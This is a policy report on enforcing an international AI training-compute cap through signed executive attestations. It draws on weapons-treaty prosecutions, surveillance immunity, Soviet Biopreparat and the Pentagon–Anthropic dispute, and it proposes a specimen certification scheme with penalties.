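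In both countries, the penalty for failing to file a declaration is lighter than the penalty for filing a false one. This makes sense under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, where a missing certificate alerts the regulator. It works less well for chemicals, because the authority may not know that a plant exists and so would not notice its missing declaration. A fine for not filing would also make no difference to someone who already risks life imprisonment for secretly making nerve agent. An AI authority would notice if the head of training at a well-known developer failed to sign, but it would need another way to find companies it had never heard of, such as records of chip purchases.

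It is unclear how often anyone enforces these rules. The British report for 2025 describes declarations, inspections and licenses but mentions no prosecutions, and it praises the cooperation of every site that the OPCW inspected. Companies may be honest because most have no reason to hide their chemicals. A developer with a forbidden model would have a much stronger reason to lie, so the lack of reported problems with chemical declarations is weak evidence of how well AI attestations would work.

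States themselves sometimes miss deadlines. The OPCW (2026) reports that three were late in declaring the production they planned for 2026 at facilities for the most dangerous chemicals.

### A treaty without inspectors

The biological treaty has nearly as many member states as the chemical one (189, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*), but it has no inspectorate. Its members exchange annual reports on matters such as high-security laboratories. Nobody checks these reports systematically, and many states do not send one. Negotiators spent years on a system of declarations and visits, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

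The Biological Weapons Convention relies on each government to police its own people, but no particular body is responsible for checking that governments themselves comply. The Soviet Union exploited this weakness to run a huge secret weapons program after joining. In 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 ordered all states to pass laws against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but it concerns terrorists and other private actors rather than governments.

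Inspectors also make criminal law more useful. An executive who signs a false chemical declaration risks having a foreign inspector compare it with the plant's records. If only the executive's own government can check, the risk of being caught depends on whether that government wants to investigate. An AI agreement that relied only on national criminal laws would have the same weakness as the biological weapons treaty, which has no inspectors, even if those laws carried heavy penalties.

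The chemical treaty's inspectors are also limited, because their routine visits cover only declared sites. A member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, but no member appears ever to have done so, probably because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing and invite retaliation.

### States that have not finished their laws

The chemical treaty's inspectorate also keeps count of which members have passed the laws that Article VII requires. Its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) gives the position on July 31, 2025:

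| Legislation | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Covers all the basic measures | 130 |
| Covers some of them | 36 |
| None reported | 27 |
| Total | 193 |

The basic measures include definitions, controls on transfers of listed chemicals, prohibitions with penalties, and a national authority. In 2013, 107 states had all of them. The number has since grown by only about two a year, although the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect more than 25 years ago. Of the 27 states with no reported law, 25 have told the OPCW that they have a draft, but some drafts have been stalled for years.

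Fifty-two states had not reported extending their criminal law to nationals abroad, even in part, which makes this one of the most common gaps. The figures come from the states themselves, and some governments admit that they lack a full overview of their own laws. The OPCW may therefore have credited some states with laws they don't have and missed laws that exist in others.

Many of the gaps are probably in countries without a chemical industry. Similar gaps would matter less for AI because few countries have enough chips for a run that reaches the cap. But a developer that wanted to break the cap would choose a country with large data centers and no law against it. Enforcement would then depend on whether the developer's home state punishes its nationals for what they do abroad.

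Keeping laws up to date has proved harder than passing them. In June 2020 the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals grew to include the Novichok nerve agents, one of which had poisoned a former Russian spy in England two years earlier. Five years later, 82 states had updated their laws to include the changes and 12 were doing so. The other 99 had not acted or had not told the OPCW. Some states avoid the problem by referring in their statute to the treaty's own list. Referring to the treaty would be important in laws that enforce a training cap, because states would probably have to lower the cap every few years as better algorithms let developers build the same model with fewer operations.

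### Who has gone to prison

Most people convicted under these laws acted alone or in small groups, and many had made or bought ricin, a poison from castor beans. In 2010 a British court sentenced Ian Davison, a white supremacist who had made ricin at home, to ten years in prison under the 1996 Act. Pascale Ferrier, a Canadian who mailed ricin to President Donald Trump in 2020, pleaded guilty under section 175 and received almost 22 years. William Krar, a Texan who had collected the ingredients for a cyanide bomb, received more than 11 years in 2004 for possessing a chemical weapon.

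Ordinary criminal law often suffices once people have died. Japan hanged 13 members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo in 2018 for crimes that included the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, and their convictions were mainly for murder. The weapons laws are most useful when police find the poison before anyone uses it. A law against oversized training runs would also have to work before the model hurt anybody.

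American prosecutors once applied section 229 too broadly. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her friend Myrlinda Haynes. Over several months in 2006 and 2007, Bond spread two toxic chemicals on Haynes's car door, mailbox and doorknob. Haynes suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon and stealing mail, and she received six years in prison.

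The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the weapons conviction in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Six justices held that Congress had not clearly meant to turn a local assault into a federal weapons crime. They observed that the government's reading of the statute would make the detergent under a kitchen sink a potential chemical weapon. The other three thought that section 229 did cover Bond, but that Congress had no constitutional power to punish such a local crime merely because a treaty called for a law.

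The majority avoided that constitutional question, so a future court could still limit what Congress can do to implement a treaty. A cap on AI training would be fairly safe, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce without relying on a treaty, and a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars is plainly commerce. Bond's case is more useful as a warning about definitions. Prosecutors could bring it because "chemical weapon" was defined so broadly, and the Court then narrowed the statute in a way its text did not suggest.

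### Suppliers to Iraq and Syria

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than a thousand tons of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The chemical has civilian uses in inks and textiles, but Iraq turned it into mustard gas, which it used against Iranian soldiers and Iraqi Kurds. Van Anraat lived in Baghdad until the American invasion of 2003, then returned to the Netherlands, where the police arrested him in 2004.

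Dutch prosecutors could not charge Frans van Anraat under the Chemical Weapons Convention because it did not exist when he delivered chemicals to Iraq. They charged him with complicity in war crimes and genocide. To prove complicity in war crimes, they had to show that Iraq had committed war crimes with the gas and that he had known what the chemicals were for. The courts found that they had proved both. They acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show that he knew of an intention to destroy the Kurds as a group. His final sentence, in 2009, was sixteen and a half years.

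Under the laws that states have passed since, knowingly supplying a weapons program is itself a crime. Prosecutors no longer have to wait for an attack or prove that a supplier's chemicals were used in a particular one. Van Anraat was convicted about two decades after his first deliveries, and a law that punished AI developers only for the eventual harm would probably be just as slow.

The Belgian case was legally much simpler. Between 2014 and 2016, three Flemish companies, AAE Chemie Trading, Anex Customs and Danmar Logistics, shipped 168 metric tons of isopropanol to Syria and Lebanon. Isopropanol is a common solvent, but it is also an ingredient of sarin, which the Syrian government had used on civilians in 2013. The treaty does not list isopropanol, but since 2013 European Union sanctions had required a license to export it to Syria in concentrated form, and the companies had none. In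 2019 a court in Antwerp fined the companies and gave two managers suspended prison sentences of four and twelve months.

The companies said they had acted in good faith. Nobody proved that their isopropanol went into a weapon, but the offense was exporting it without a license, so no such proof was needed. This explains why the case took only a few years and why the sentences were so light. An AI law could likewise combine a minor offense that is easy to prove, such as starting a large run without declaring it, with a serious one for knowingly breaking the cap.

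### Officials who served a weapons program

On paper, some of these laws apply to people who work for the state. Section 229 exempts American agencies only for holding or transferring chemical weapons that are awaiting destruction, not for developing or using them. The British Act of 1996 is more explicit. It exempts the Crown, meaning the state, from criminal liability, though a court can declare the Crown's conduct unlawful. It applies to public servants as it does to everyone else. A British government chemist who followed an order to make sarin for an attack would therefore risk life imprisonment, but only if the Attorney General, a member of the same government, agreed to the prosecution.

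No government appears to have used such a law against its own officials for a program it was still running. The closest trials came after a change of regime. Wouter Basson, an army doctor, had led apartheid South Africa's chemical and biological weapons program. After the transition to democracy, prosecutors charged him with murder, fraud and drug offenses rather than with breaking the biological treaty, which South Africa had joined in 1975. The judge dismissed several charges of conspiring to kill people abroad, ruling that South African courts could not try them, and acquitted Basson of the rest in 2002. The Constitutional Court later found that the judge had been wrong to dismiss those charges, but Basson was never convicted on any charge.

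In Iraq, a court set up after the 2003 invasion sentenced Saddam Hussein's cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid to death for the gas attack that killed about 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988. He had directed the use of the weapons, and he would have been safe from prosecution if his government had survived.

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet chemical weapons program, revealed in 1992 that it had developed a new class of nerve agents, now known as Novichoks, and that work had continued while Moscow was negotiating the ban. Russia arrested him for disclosing state secrets but did not charge the officials who had run the program. It tried him in secret in 1994, then dropped the case after protests at home and abroad.

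## When the state itself orders the violation

If a government orders a developer to break a cap on AI training, its prosecutors probably won't charge executives for signing false attestations, because they work for the government that ordered the violation. They may instead charge whoever tells the truth, as Russian prosecutors did with Vil Mirzayanov. This is the central objection to using personal liability in an agreement between rival states, and how strong it is depends on the government's role in the violation.

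| The government's part | What happens | What a false signer has to fear |
|---|---|---|
| The company defies it | The developer disguises a forbidden run as customer service | Prosecution at home |
| It looks away | Officials suspect the run but want the model, so they do not inspect | Prosecution if the policy or the government changes |
| It is in command | A ministry orders the run and tells the developer what to declare | Little at home, and perhaps prosecution abroad |

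Outsiders may struggle to tell these situations apart. In February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment program, confessed on television to passing nuclear technology to other countries and said the government had not authorized it. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him. People still disagree about how much the government knew. A government that had ordered a forbidden training run could similarly have an executive take the blame, and a false attestation the executive had signed would make the story more convincing.

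### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. A year later it set up Biopreparat, according to *Biopreparat*, a profile by the Federation of American Scientists. Biopreparat was officially a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines, with some forty research and production sites. About half of its staff developed new weapons, while the rest worked on cures and antidotes, which gave outsiders an innocent explanation for the laboratories.

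The orders came from the top of the Soviet state. According to slides from CISSM (2019), a University of Maryland research center, a commission for military industry oversaw the program and a small directorate of the General Staff ran its military part. No prosecutor there would have charged a Biopreparat director for making a false statement that these bodies wanted.

Some of the scientists knew that their work broke the treaty. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director, recalled in his memoir that when he joined, a security officer told him about the ban but said the Americans were lying about obeying it. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, also describes a Soviet belief that the United States had never ended its own program. An AI engineer who thinks the rival state is cheating may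 likewise sign a false attestation without feeling guilty.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989, sixteen years after Biopreparat was founded. Alibek defected in 1992. By his account, Biopreparat employed some 30,000 people at its peak, so having many insiders was not enough by itself to expose the secret quickly.

Zilinskas writes that their disclosures covered only the "ostensibly civilian part" of the program, and that the larger part, under the Ministry of Defense, remained unknown to outsiders. Signed statements from commercial AI developers would likewise miss a forbidden run if a government moved it to a military data center.

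According to FAS, President Boris Yeltsin told Western leaders about the Soviet biological weapons program in January 1992 and banned it by decree. Russia does not appear to have prosecuted anyone for running it. Grey Dynamics' *Sons of Biopreparat* reports that Russian officials later withdrew the admission.

### Immunity for the telephone companies

After the September 11, 2001, attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without the court orders that surveillance law normally required. The NSA needed help from telephone companies, and the government sent them letters stating that the president had authorized the program and that it was lawful. Several companies cooperated. According to a lawyer for Qwest's former chief executive, Qwest refused to hand over its customers' call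 records without legal process.

The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005, and customers filed more than forty lawsuits. Illegal surveillance was also a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, but prosecutors charged neither the companies nor the officials. In July 2008 Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity from the lawsuits. The same government that had asked for the companies' help could now have a case dismissed. To do so, the attorney general had to certify either that the company had acted on a written assurance of the kind the government had sent, or that it had not helped at all. The judge could check the evidence for the certification, but the public ruling could not reveal which of the two grounds applied.

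Supporters of immunity thought it unfair to punish companies for trusting official assurances in an emergency, and feared companies would refuse to help next time. Critics replied that fear of lawsuits gives companies good reason to insist on a court order. For a training cap, the critics have the better argument, because an executive who expects immunity has little reason to refuse an illegal request. A treaty could forbid such immunity, but a government that was already breaking the cap would probably ignore that clause too.

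### Secrecy, pardons and duties to assist

A government can also classify the run. An American engineer who then told a foreign verifier about it would risk prosecution under the Espionage Act. President Barack Obama's 2009 order on classification barred officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, but the officials who wanted the run would also decide whether it was a violation.

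American law requires public companies to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls, but since 1977 it has exempted anyone who departs from these rules on the written directive of an agency head, under presidential authority, in a matter of national security. The exemption does not cover the certificates that executives sign. A similar clause in an AI law could excuse a developer from logging a government run, and an executive might then truthfully certify that the incomplete log met every legal requirement.

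Even if prosecutors bring charges, the signer may claim to have acted on public authority. In 1971 a secret White House unit sent men to break into the office of Daniel Ellsberg's psychiatrist after Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers. A federal appeals court reversed the convictions of two of the burglars, Bernard Barker and Eugenio Martinez, in 1976 because they might reasonably have believed that the official who recruited them had authority to approve the break-in. Most American courts now require the official to have actually had that authority, but an executive with a written order from a cabinet member would have a stronger claim than the burglars did.

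A president can also end a federal case with a pardon. In 1992 an independent prosecutor charged former Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger with perjury and false statements over the secret sale of arms to Iran. The prosecutor had found handwritten notes by Weinberger that contradicted his statements. President George H. W. Bush pardoned him less than two weeks before the trial. A president could likewise spare a signer from punishment, even with that much evidence against them.

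Some laws require people to help the state. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work and to keep what they learn about it secret. The text limits this duty to what the law allows, and Chinese officials have denied that it requires companies to break other countries' laws. But if Chinese intelligence agencies took part in a forbidden run, an engineer who revealed it to a foreign inspector could be breaking Chinese law. The United States can also compel communications companies to assist with surveillance and keep it secret.

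### The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic

A government can penalize refusal without bringing a criminal charge. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, nobody accused either side of breaking an arms agreement.

On February 24, 2026, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to allow "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

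Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) reports that no American company had received a supply chain risk designation before.

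In the California case, which Anthropic won in August, Judge Rita Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage, since they had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation and one had written that the two sides were very close to a deal. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it may do, but it does not justify forbidding contractors to use Claude in their civilian work.

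The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In April it declined to suspend the separate designation under its review, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it ruled two to one for the department. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that balancing the competing risks is up to the president and the defense secretary.

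Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided whether to do so by November 20. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

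A developer that refused to take part in a secret violation would be in a worse position than Anthropic was. Anthropic could explain its refusal publicly because the dispute was about contract terms, and it had the money to fight in two courts. Secrecy law might keep the other developer from telling even its investors why it had lost its contracts. Judges who defer to the government on which supplier to trust would probably also defer to it on a secret training run.

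### Prosecution and sanctions from abroad

The rival state's prosecutors do not work for the government that ordered the run, but they have to get custody of the signer. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had cheated on American emissions tests, and US prosecutors later charged several of its German managers. Germany's constitution forbids extraditing citizens to countries outside the European Union, so the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, and others were safe from extradition while they stayed in Germany. But Oliver Schmidt, who had dealt with American regulators for Volkswagen, took a holiday in Florida. Agents arrested him at Miami airport in January 2017, and a judge later sentenced him to seven years in prison.

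Germany also brought its own cases, and in May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and sent two of them to prison. But Volkswagen had broken German law for its own profit, and a government that had ordered the cheating would have had no reason to prosecute anyone for it.

China does not extradite its citizens either, and has no extradition treaty with the United States. A signer from one country would therefore mainly risk arrest while traveling in a third country, and the signer's government might retaliate against that country. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, because American prosecutors accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran. China detained two Canadians days later. It released them in September 2021, when a deal with the prosecutors let Meng go home. Few countries would want to risk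 similar retaliation by arresting the head of training at a Chinese or American developer.

Governments can sanction people they cannot arrest. Since 2018 the European Union has been able to freeze the assets of people involved in chemical weapons and ban them from entering. In 2020 it sanctioned six Russians and a research institute over the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also lists sanctions and visa bans among its means of pressure. A weapons chemist who has no money abroad and rarely travels loses little from this. AI researchers might lose more, since many attend foreign conferences and could earn high salaries abroad. But sanctions could also make them more dependent on the government that ordered the violation.

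### Following orders

International criminal law can hold people responsible even if their own government ordered the act. Under the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, a superior's order did not excuse a crime, though it could reduce the sentence. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) is slightly more lenient. It accepts a superior's order as a defense only if the person had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and if the order was not manifestly unlawful.

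Attestations would also be useful under an AI law with the same rule, because an engineer who had signed a statement about the cap every quarter could hardly claim not to know that a run above it was forbidden. However, a duty to assist the state might satisfy the first condition, so the AI law would have to override that duty.

No international court can currently try someone for training an AI model that is too large. The International Criminal Court covers only genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, and neither the United States nor China is a member. The notes to *Article IX* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It suggest that states might explore extending crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence at humanity's expense. But the draft leaves penalties to each country's own agencies, so a government could still refuse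 to prosecute.

The trials of German industrialists are the best-known precedent for punishing business leaders who served a criminal state. In 1947 and 1948, American tribunals at Nuremberg tried 41 men from the Flick, IG Farben and Krupp companies and convicted 27, mostly for using forced labor or plundering occupied countries. In the Flick case, the judges accepted that some defendants had used forced labor because they feared the regime. But they convicted Friedrich Flick and his deputy Bernhard Weiss because Weiss, with Flick's approval, had sought extra production that needed more prisoners. Under that reasoning, a court might acquit an AI executive who reluctantly obeyed a government order but would convict one who had lobbied for it.

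The sentences were reduced once politics changed. A tribunal sentenced Alfried Krupp to twelve years in prison and confiscated his property, but American authorities released him in 1951 and returned the property. More fundamentally, these trials were possible only because Germany had lost the war and foreign armies occupied it. That is very unlikely to happen to the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons.

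### Waiting for the next government

A change of government at home is a more realistic threat to someone who signs a false attestation. After German reunification, courts convicted East German border guards and their superiors over the killing of people trying to escape. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the convictions of three senior officials, relying partly on East Germany's own written laws, which protected life even though the state ignored them in practice. A later government could therefore enforce a law against false attestations even if the government that passed it never did.

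Democracies change governments more often, but a new government may prefer not to pursue violations committed under the last one. In 2009 the Obama administration promised not to prosecute interrogators who had followed Justice Department advice that their methods were legal. The department later investigated cases in which interrogators had gone beyond that advice, including two deaths, and closed the last of them in 2012 without charges.

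Statutes of limitations also protect signers who attest falsely. Most US federal crimes must be charged within five years, so if a president serves eight years, the next administration could not prosecute a false attestation made in the first three. Legislators could set a twenty-year limit for AI attestations, but even that would do little to deter a signer who expects the ruling party to stay in power.

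### Asylum

Other countries could protect people who tell the truth rather than punish those who sign false attestations. *Article X*, from the same If Anyone Builds It draft treaty, would require members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe passage. It would also void contracts that forbid whistleblowing and treat retaliation as a separate violation.

Asylum helps only those who can leave. A government that ordered the violation could take the signers' passports or keep their relatives at home. It would probably not worry about a second violation when it is already breaking the cap, although an inspector who asks to meet a particular signer would notice if that person had vanished. Many people would see an American engineer who fled to China as a traitor, and might therefore doubt the engineer's story. An engineer who fled to a neutral country would probably be more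 credible, as long as that country could resist pressure to send the engineer back.

### What a false signature costs the state

Supporters of attestations can still make a weaker argument. A government that orders a violation can also get false signatures, but to do so it may have to tell more people about the violation, leave documents behind, or replace signers who refuse. Any of these could help a foreign verifier.

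The NSA's surveillance program provides some support for this. In March 2004 James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify that all of it was legal. The White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, signed instead, and the program continued. But Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign, and within days President Bush agreed to changes. The substitution was also recorded in the government's letters to the telephone companies. A Senate committee reported in 2007 that one letter cited the White House counsel's opinion that the program was lawful, whereas the others cited the attorney general's.

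A required signature thus gave Comey a chance to change a secret program. But he had unusual leverage, because the resignation of the country's top law enforcement officials would have badly hurt a president seeking reelection. A head of training who resigned from an AI developer would have much less leverage. And the public did not hear about the program until late 2005.

Records can survive a government cover-up. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB seized medical records. Two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, secretly kept tissue samples and notes, which helped to establish the real cause after the Soviet Union collapsed. Attestations sent directly to a foreign verifier would be more likely to survive than those hidden records, because the government could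 not destroy the verifier's copies. But unlike the tissue samples, a false attestation does not reveal what happened, and only helps to identify who lied once other evidence exposes the run.

The number of extra insiders may also be small. A government can give false figures to signers who do not know about the run, or choose signers who share its aims. If it tells reluctant signers about the run, the same fear may keep them all silent.

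Replacements are easier to see from outside. Suppose a developer has ten required signers, and a fifth of them normally leave each year. If they leave independently, two or more will leave in about one in twelve quarters, so replacing two who refuse would not look very suspicious. Four or more would leave by chance in about one in a thousand quarters. The verifier could then ask to interview those who left, preferably in another country, but the government would have a strong reason not to let them travel.

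## How a certification scheme for an AI agreement could be written

No existing attestation or reporting regime was designed for two states that distrust each other, so an AI agreement would have to combine parts of several.

| Regime | Who signs or reports, and to whom | Knowledge required | Maximum penalty | Protection from dismissal | Independent evidence | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
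| Company accounts | Chief executive and finance chief, to the SEC | Knowing the report falls short | 10 or 20 years | For giving evidence of fraud | Outside audit | One finance chief quit over it; prosecutions for false certification alone are rare |
| Facebook privacy order | Chief executive and compliance officers, to the FTC | Knowing lie | 5 years | Independent directors must approve removal of a compliance officer | Outside assessor | FTC alleged wide gaps but no false certificate |
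| Arms exports | Empowered official, to the State Department | Willful falsehood | 20 years | Written right to refuse | Government review, some checks on buyers | No public count of refusals |
| Defense secrets | Contractor, through its security officer, to the security agency | Knowing lie | Loss of clearance; 5 years for lying | At some foreign-owned contractors | Government reviews | One contractor stayed silent before a mass shooting |
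| Aircraft approval | Boeing designee, to the FAA | None set for unreported concerns | Fines for managers who interfere | Ban on interference | FAA checks some findings | Designees knew of problems with MCAS; no sign they told the FAA |
| Nuclear custody | Everyone in the reliability program, to supervisors | Awareness of a problem | Loss of post, sometimes criminal charges | Temporary suspension instead of removal | Seals, locks, inspections | Cheating by 79 officers came out by accident |
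| Chemical declarations (UK) | Company, to its government, which informs the OPCW | Knowing lie | 2 years | None specific | International inspections | No prosecutions in the 2025 report |
| State AI laws | Developer, to the public and the state | Lack of good faith or reasonable grounds | Fines of $1 million to $3 million | Varies | Audits in Illinois from 2028 | Too new to judge |
| AI assessors in 2026 | Outside researchers, to the public | None | None | Another employer pays them | Their own access | Useful findings, heavy redactions |

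The evidence behind a statement probably matters more than the length of the prison term for a false one. A finance chief and an empowered official both risk up to 20 years, but auditors have checked the finance chief's figures, while the official may have only the buyer's papers to rely on.

An empowered official has a protected right to refuse but no duty to report, while a security officer usually has a duty to report but no such protection. Signers at an AI developer would need both protection and a duty to report, because a colleague could sign instead if a refusal stayed inside the company.

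Of the regimes in the table, only the chemical treaty sends companies' figures to an international body, and the company, rather than a named person, is usually responsible for them. None of the regimes combines a named signer, protection for a person who refuses to sign, and a recipient abroad.

### A specimen attestation

Published proposals already include some parts of such a scheme. Scher would collect statements from several divisions, and *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* would add audits and an oversight body. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists four ways to verify what developers do, one of which is enabling employees to "credibly attest" to their employers' claims. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have each developer name an officer responsible for its safety framework.

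None of these proposals appears to include a text for people to sign. The specimen below, its numbers, its division of work among signers and the two tests that follow are original to this report. The specimen assumes the cap of 10²⁶ operations and measures clusters in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip.

> I certify the following for the quarter ending March 31:
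>
> 1. Annex A lists every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents that the company owned, rented or controlled on any day of the quarter.
> 2. Annex B lists every training run that has passed 10²⁵ operations or has approval to do so, with its clusters, dates, total so far and approved total.
> 3. The largest actual or approved total in Annex B is ______ operations.
> 4. The job logs account for at least 95 percent of the available chip-hours on each cluster in Annex A. Annex C explains the rest.
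> 5. Nobody inside or outside the company has told me to omit, relabel or misstate a cluster or run, and I know of no such instruction to anyone else, except as disclosed in Annex D.
> 6. I carried out the checks required for my post, and I know of nothing that makes this statement false or misleading.

The first four clauses cover the four possible problems that Baker and colleagues identify with a developer's declarations. The developer may have left out a cluster (clause 1), described a run falsely (clause 2), honestly reported a run that breaks the rules (clause 3), or hidden a job on a declared cluster (clause 4).

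At 40 percent of their peak speed, 1,000 H100s would take about eight years to reach the cap, so one undeclared cluster below the limit is of little use for cheating. But several such clusters could share a run, so the law should count clusters that do so as one. The 5 percent allowance in clause 4 also needs scrutiny, because on a cluster of 100,000 chips it amounts to 5,000 chips, which could reach the cap in about 19 months.

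The agreement would also have to define its units. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that a limit can apply to total operations or to processing speed. The specimen uses total operations for runs and speed for clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counts the higher of the actual operations and their equivalent in a standard 16-bit number format, so a developer cannot lower its total by changing formats. The FRONTIER Act counts later substantial modifications of a model together with its original training, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Under that rule, a developer that trained a model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and improved it with another 0.2 × 10²⁶ would have broken the cap.

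"Our models are safe" would be a much worse statement to certify. Suppose a developer secretly uses 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that turns out to be harmless. The certificate would be true even though the developer had broken the agreement. If the model instead helped criminals a year later, prosecutors would have to prove that the executive knew it was unsafe when signing, and the executive could point to favorable test results. To prove that the executive lied in clause 3, prosecutors would need the log and evidence that the executive had seen the total.

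### Who signs which clause

Baker and colleagues also list the employees who would probably know about each kind of violation. Finance and purchasing staff would notice an undeclared cluster, for example, while the people who manage a declared cluster would notice a hidden job. The clauses can follow what each person sees:

| Signer | What the signer can observe | Clauses | Required check |
|---|---|---|---|
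| Head of compute | Clusters, job schedules, idle chips | 1 and 4 | Compare logs with available chip-hours |
| Head of research | Purpose, size and approval of runs | 2 and 3 | Inspect the settings of the ten largest jobs |
| Head of security | Disabled logs, hidden accounts, isolated networks | 4 | Search for gaps in logging |
| Finance chief | Chip purchases, rentals, power bills | 1 | Match spending to Annex A |
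| Chief executive | Company-wide plans, outside instructions | 1 to 4 | Read every exception in its original wording |

All five would also sign clauses 5 and 6. By the same logic, a US Senate bill on unlawful employment, reproduced on Congress.wiki, pairs the chief executive with the head of human resources.

Before the five sign, the engineer responsible for each cluster and the leader of each training team would sign sub-certifications for their own logs and runs. Any exceptions they list would go to the national authority as well as to their superiors.

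An embedded compliance officer would question the signers separately and report any discrepancy, refusal or sudden departure to the national authority. The officer would not vouch for the figures, since that would make the officer an easy scapegoat. The company would need the authority's consent to appoint or dismiss the officer, as with security officers at some foreign-owned contractors.

### Timing, refusal and penalties

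A quarterly signature can come too late, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s can reach the cap in 29 days. The head of research should therefore give notice two weeks before any run meant to exceed 10²⁵ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further and would require inspectors' written approval before any run above 10²² operations.

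After each quarter, engineers would have five days to submit sub-certifications, and the five senior signers would have fifteen days to sign. Changes such as a new cluster would need a signed update within four business days, the deadline ARI proposes for reporting major changes in how much of its research a developer has automated.

Signers could correct anything without penalty within ten days of signing. After that, only signers who had not ordered the run and who came forward before inspectors asked about it would have immunity. ARI would also protect developers that correct their own errors in good faith, and would never penalize a developer for a truthful disclosure alone. Under a cap, the run itself would still be a violation even if disclosing it went unpunished.

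A signer who refused to certify would send a short form directly to the authority. Inspectors would visit within five business days, and the company could not dismiss, demote or replace the signer for a year without the authority's consent. A signer who left for any reason would file a final statement covering the quarter up to their last day, so they could not avoid making a statement by resigning.

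The signed page would go to the national authority and the rival state's verifier at the same time. The annexes contain more sensitive details, so they would stay at the company for inspectors to read. The verifier would receive only a hash of each annex, a short code that would no longer match the file if anyone altered it.

Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls for serious criminal and civil penalties for material non-compliance. Unlike the chemical treaty, the agreement itself should set minimum penalties. Each state's law could then include these offenses:

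- Signing a statement while knowing that it is false or misleading, or while deliberately avoiding the truth: up to ten years in prison.
- Ordering a false signature or punishing a refusal: up to ten years.
- Signing without carrying out the required checks: a fine and a ban from similar posts.
- Starting a run above 10²⁵ operations without notice: a daily fine on the company, with no need to prove intent.

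Knowingly breaking the cap would be a separate and more serious crime.

### Two tests

Suppose a developer starts a training run on 20,000 H100s on January 1 and labels it customer service. The run will cross the cap in late May. In the first test, the company hides the run from its government, and in the second, the government has ordered it.

| Step | Company hides the run | Government orders the run |
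|---|---|---|
| Notice before the run | Missed, because the company does not file one | Missed, because officials agree to the omission |
| Sub-certifications, April 5 | Caught if an engineer lists the job as unexplained | Missed, because the authority buries any warning |
| Finance check | Caught if someone asks which customers used the chips | Missed if officials supply a cover story |
| Signatures, April 15 | Caught if anyone refuses | A missing or new name may alert the verifier |
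| Inspection | Caught if other records contradict the logs | Caught only if foreign inspectors get access and find evidence |
| After exposure | Signers face prosecution at home | Signers are probably safe at home unless the government changes |

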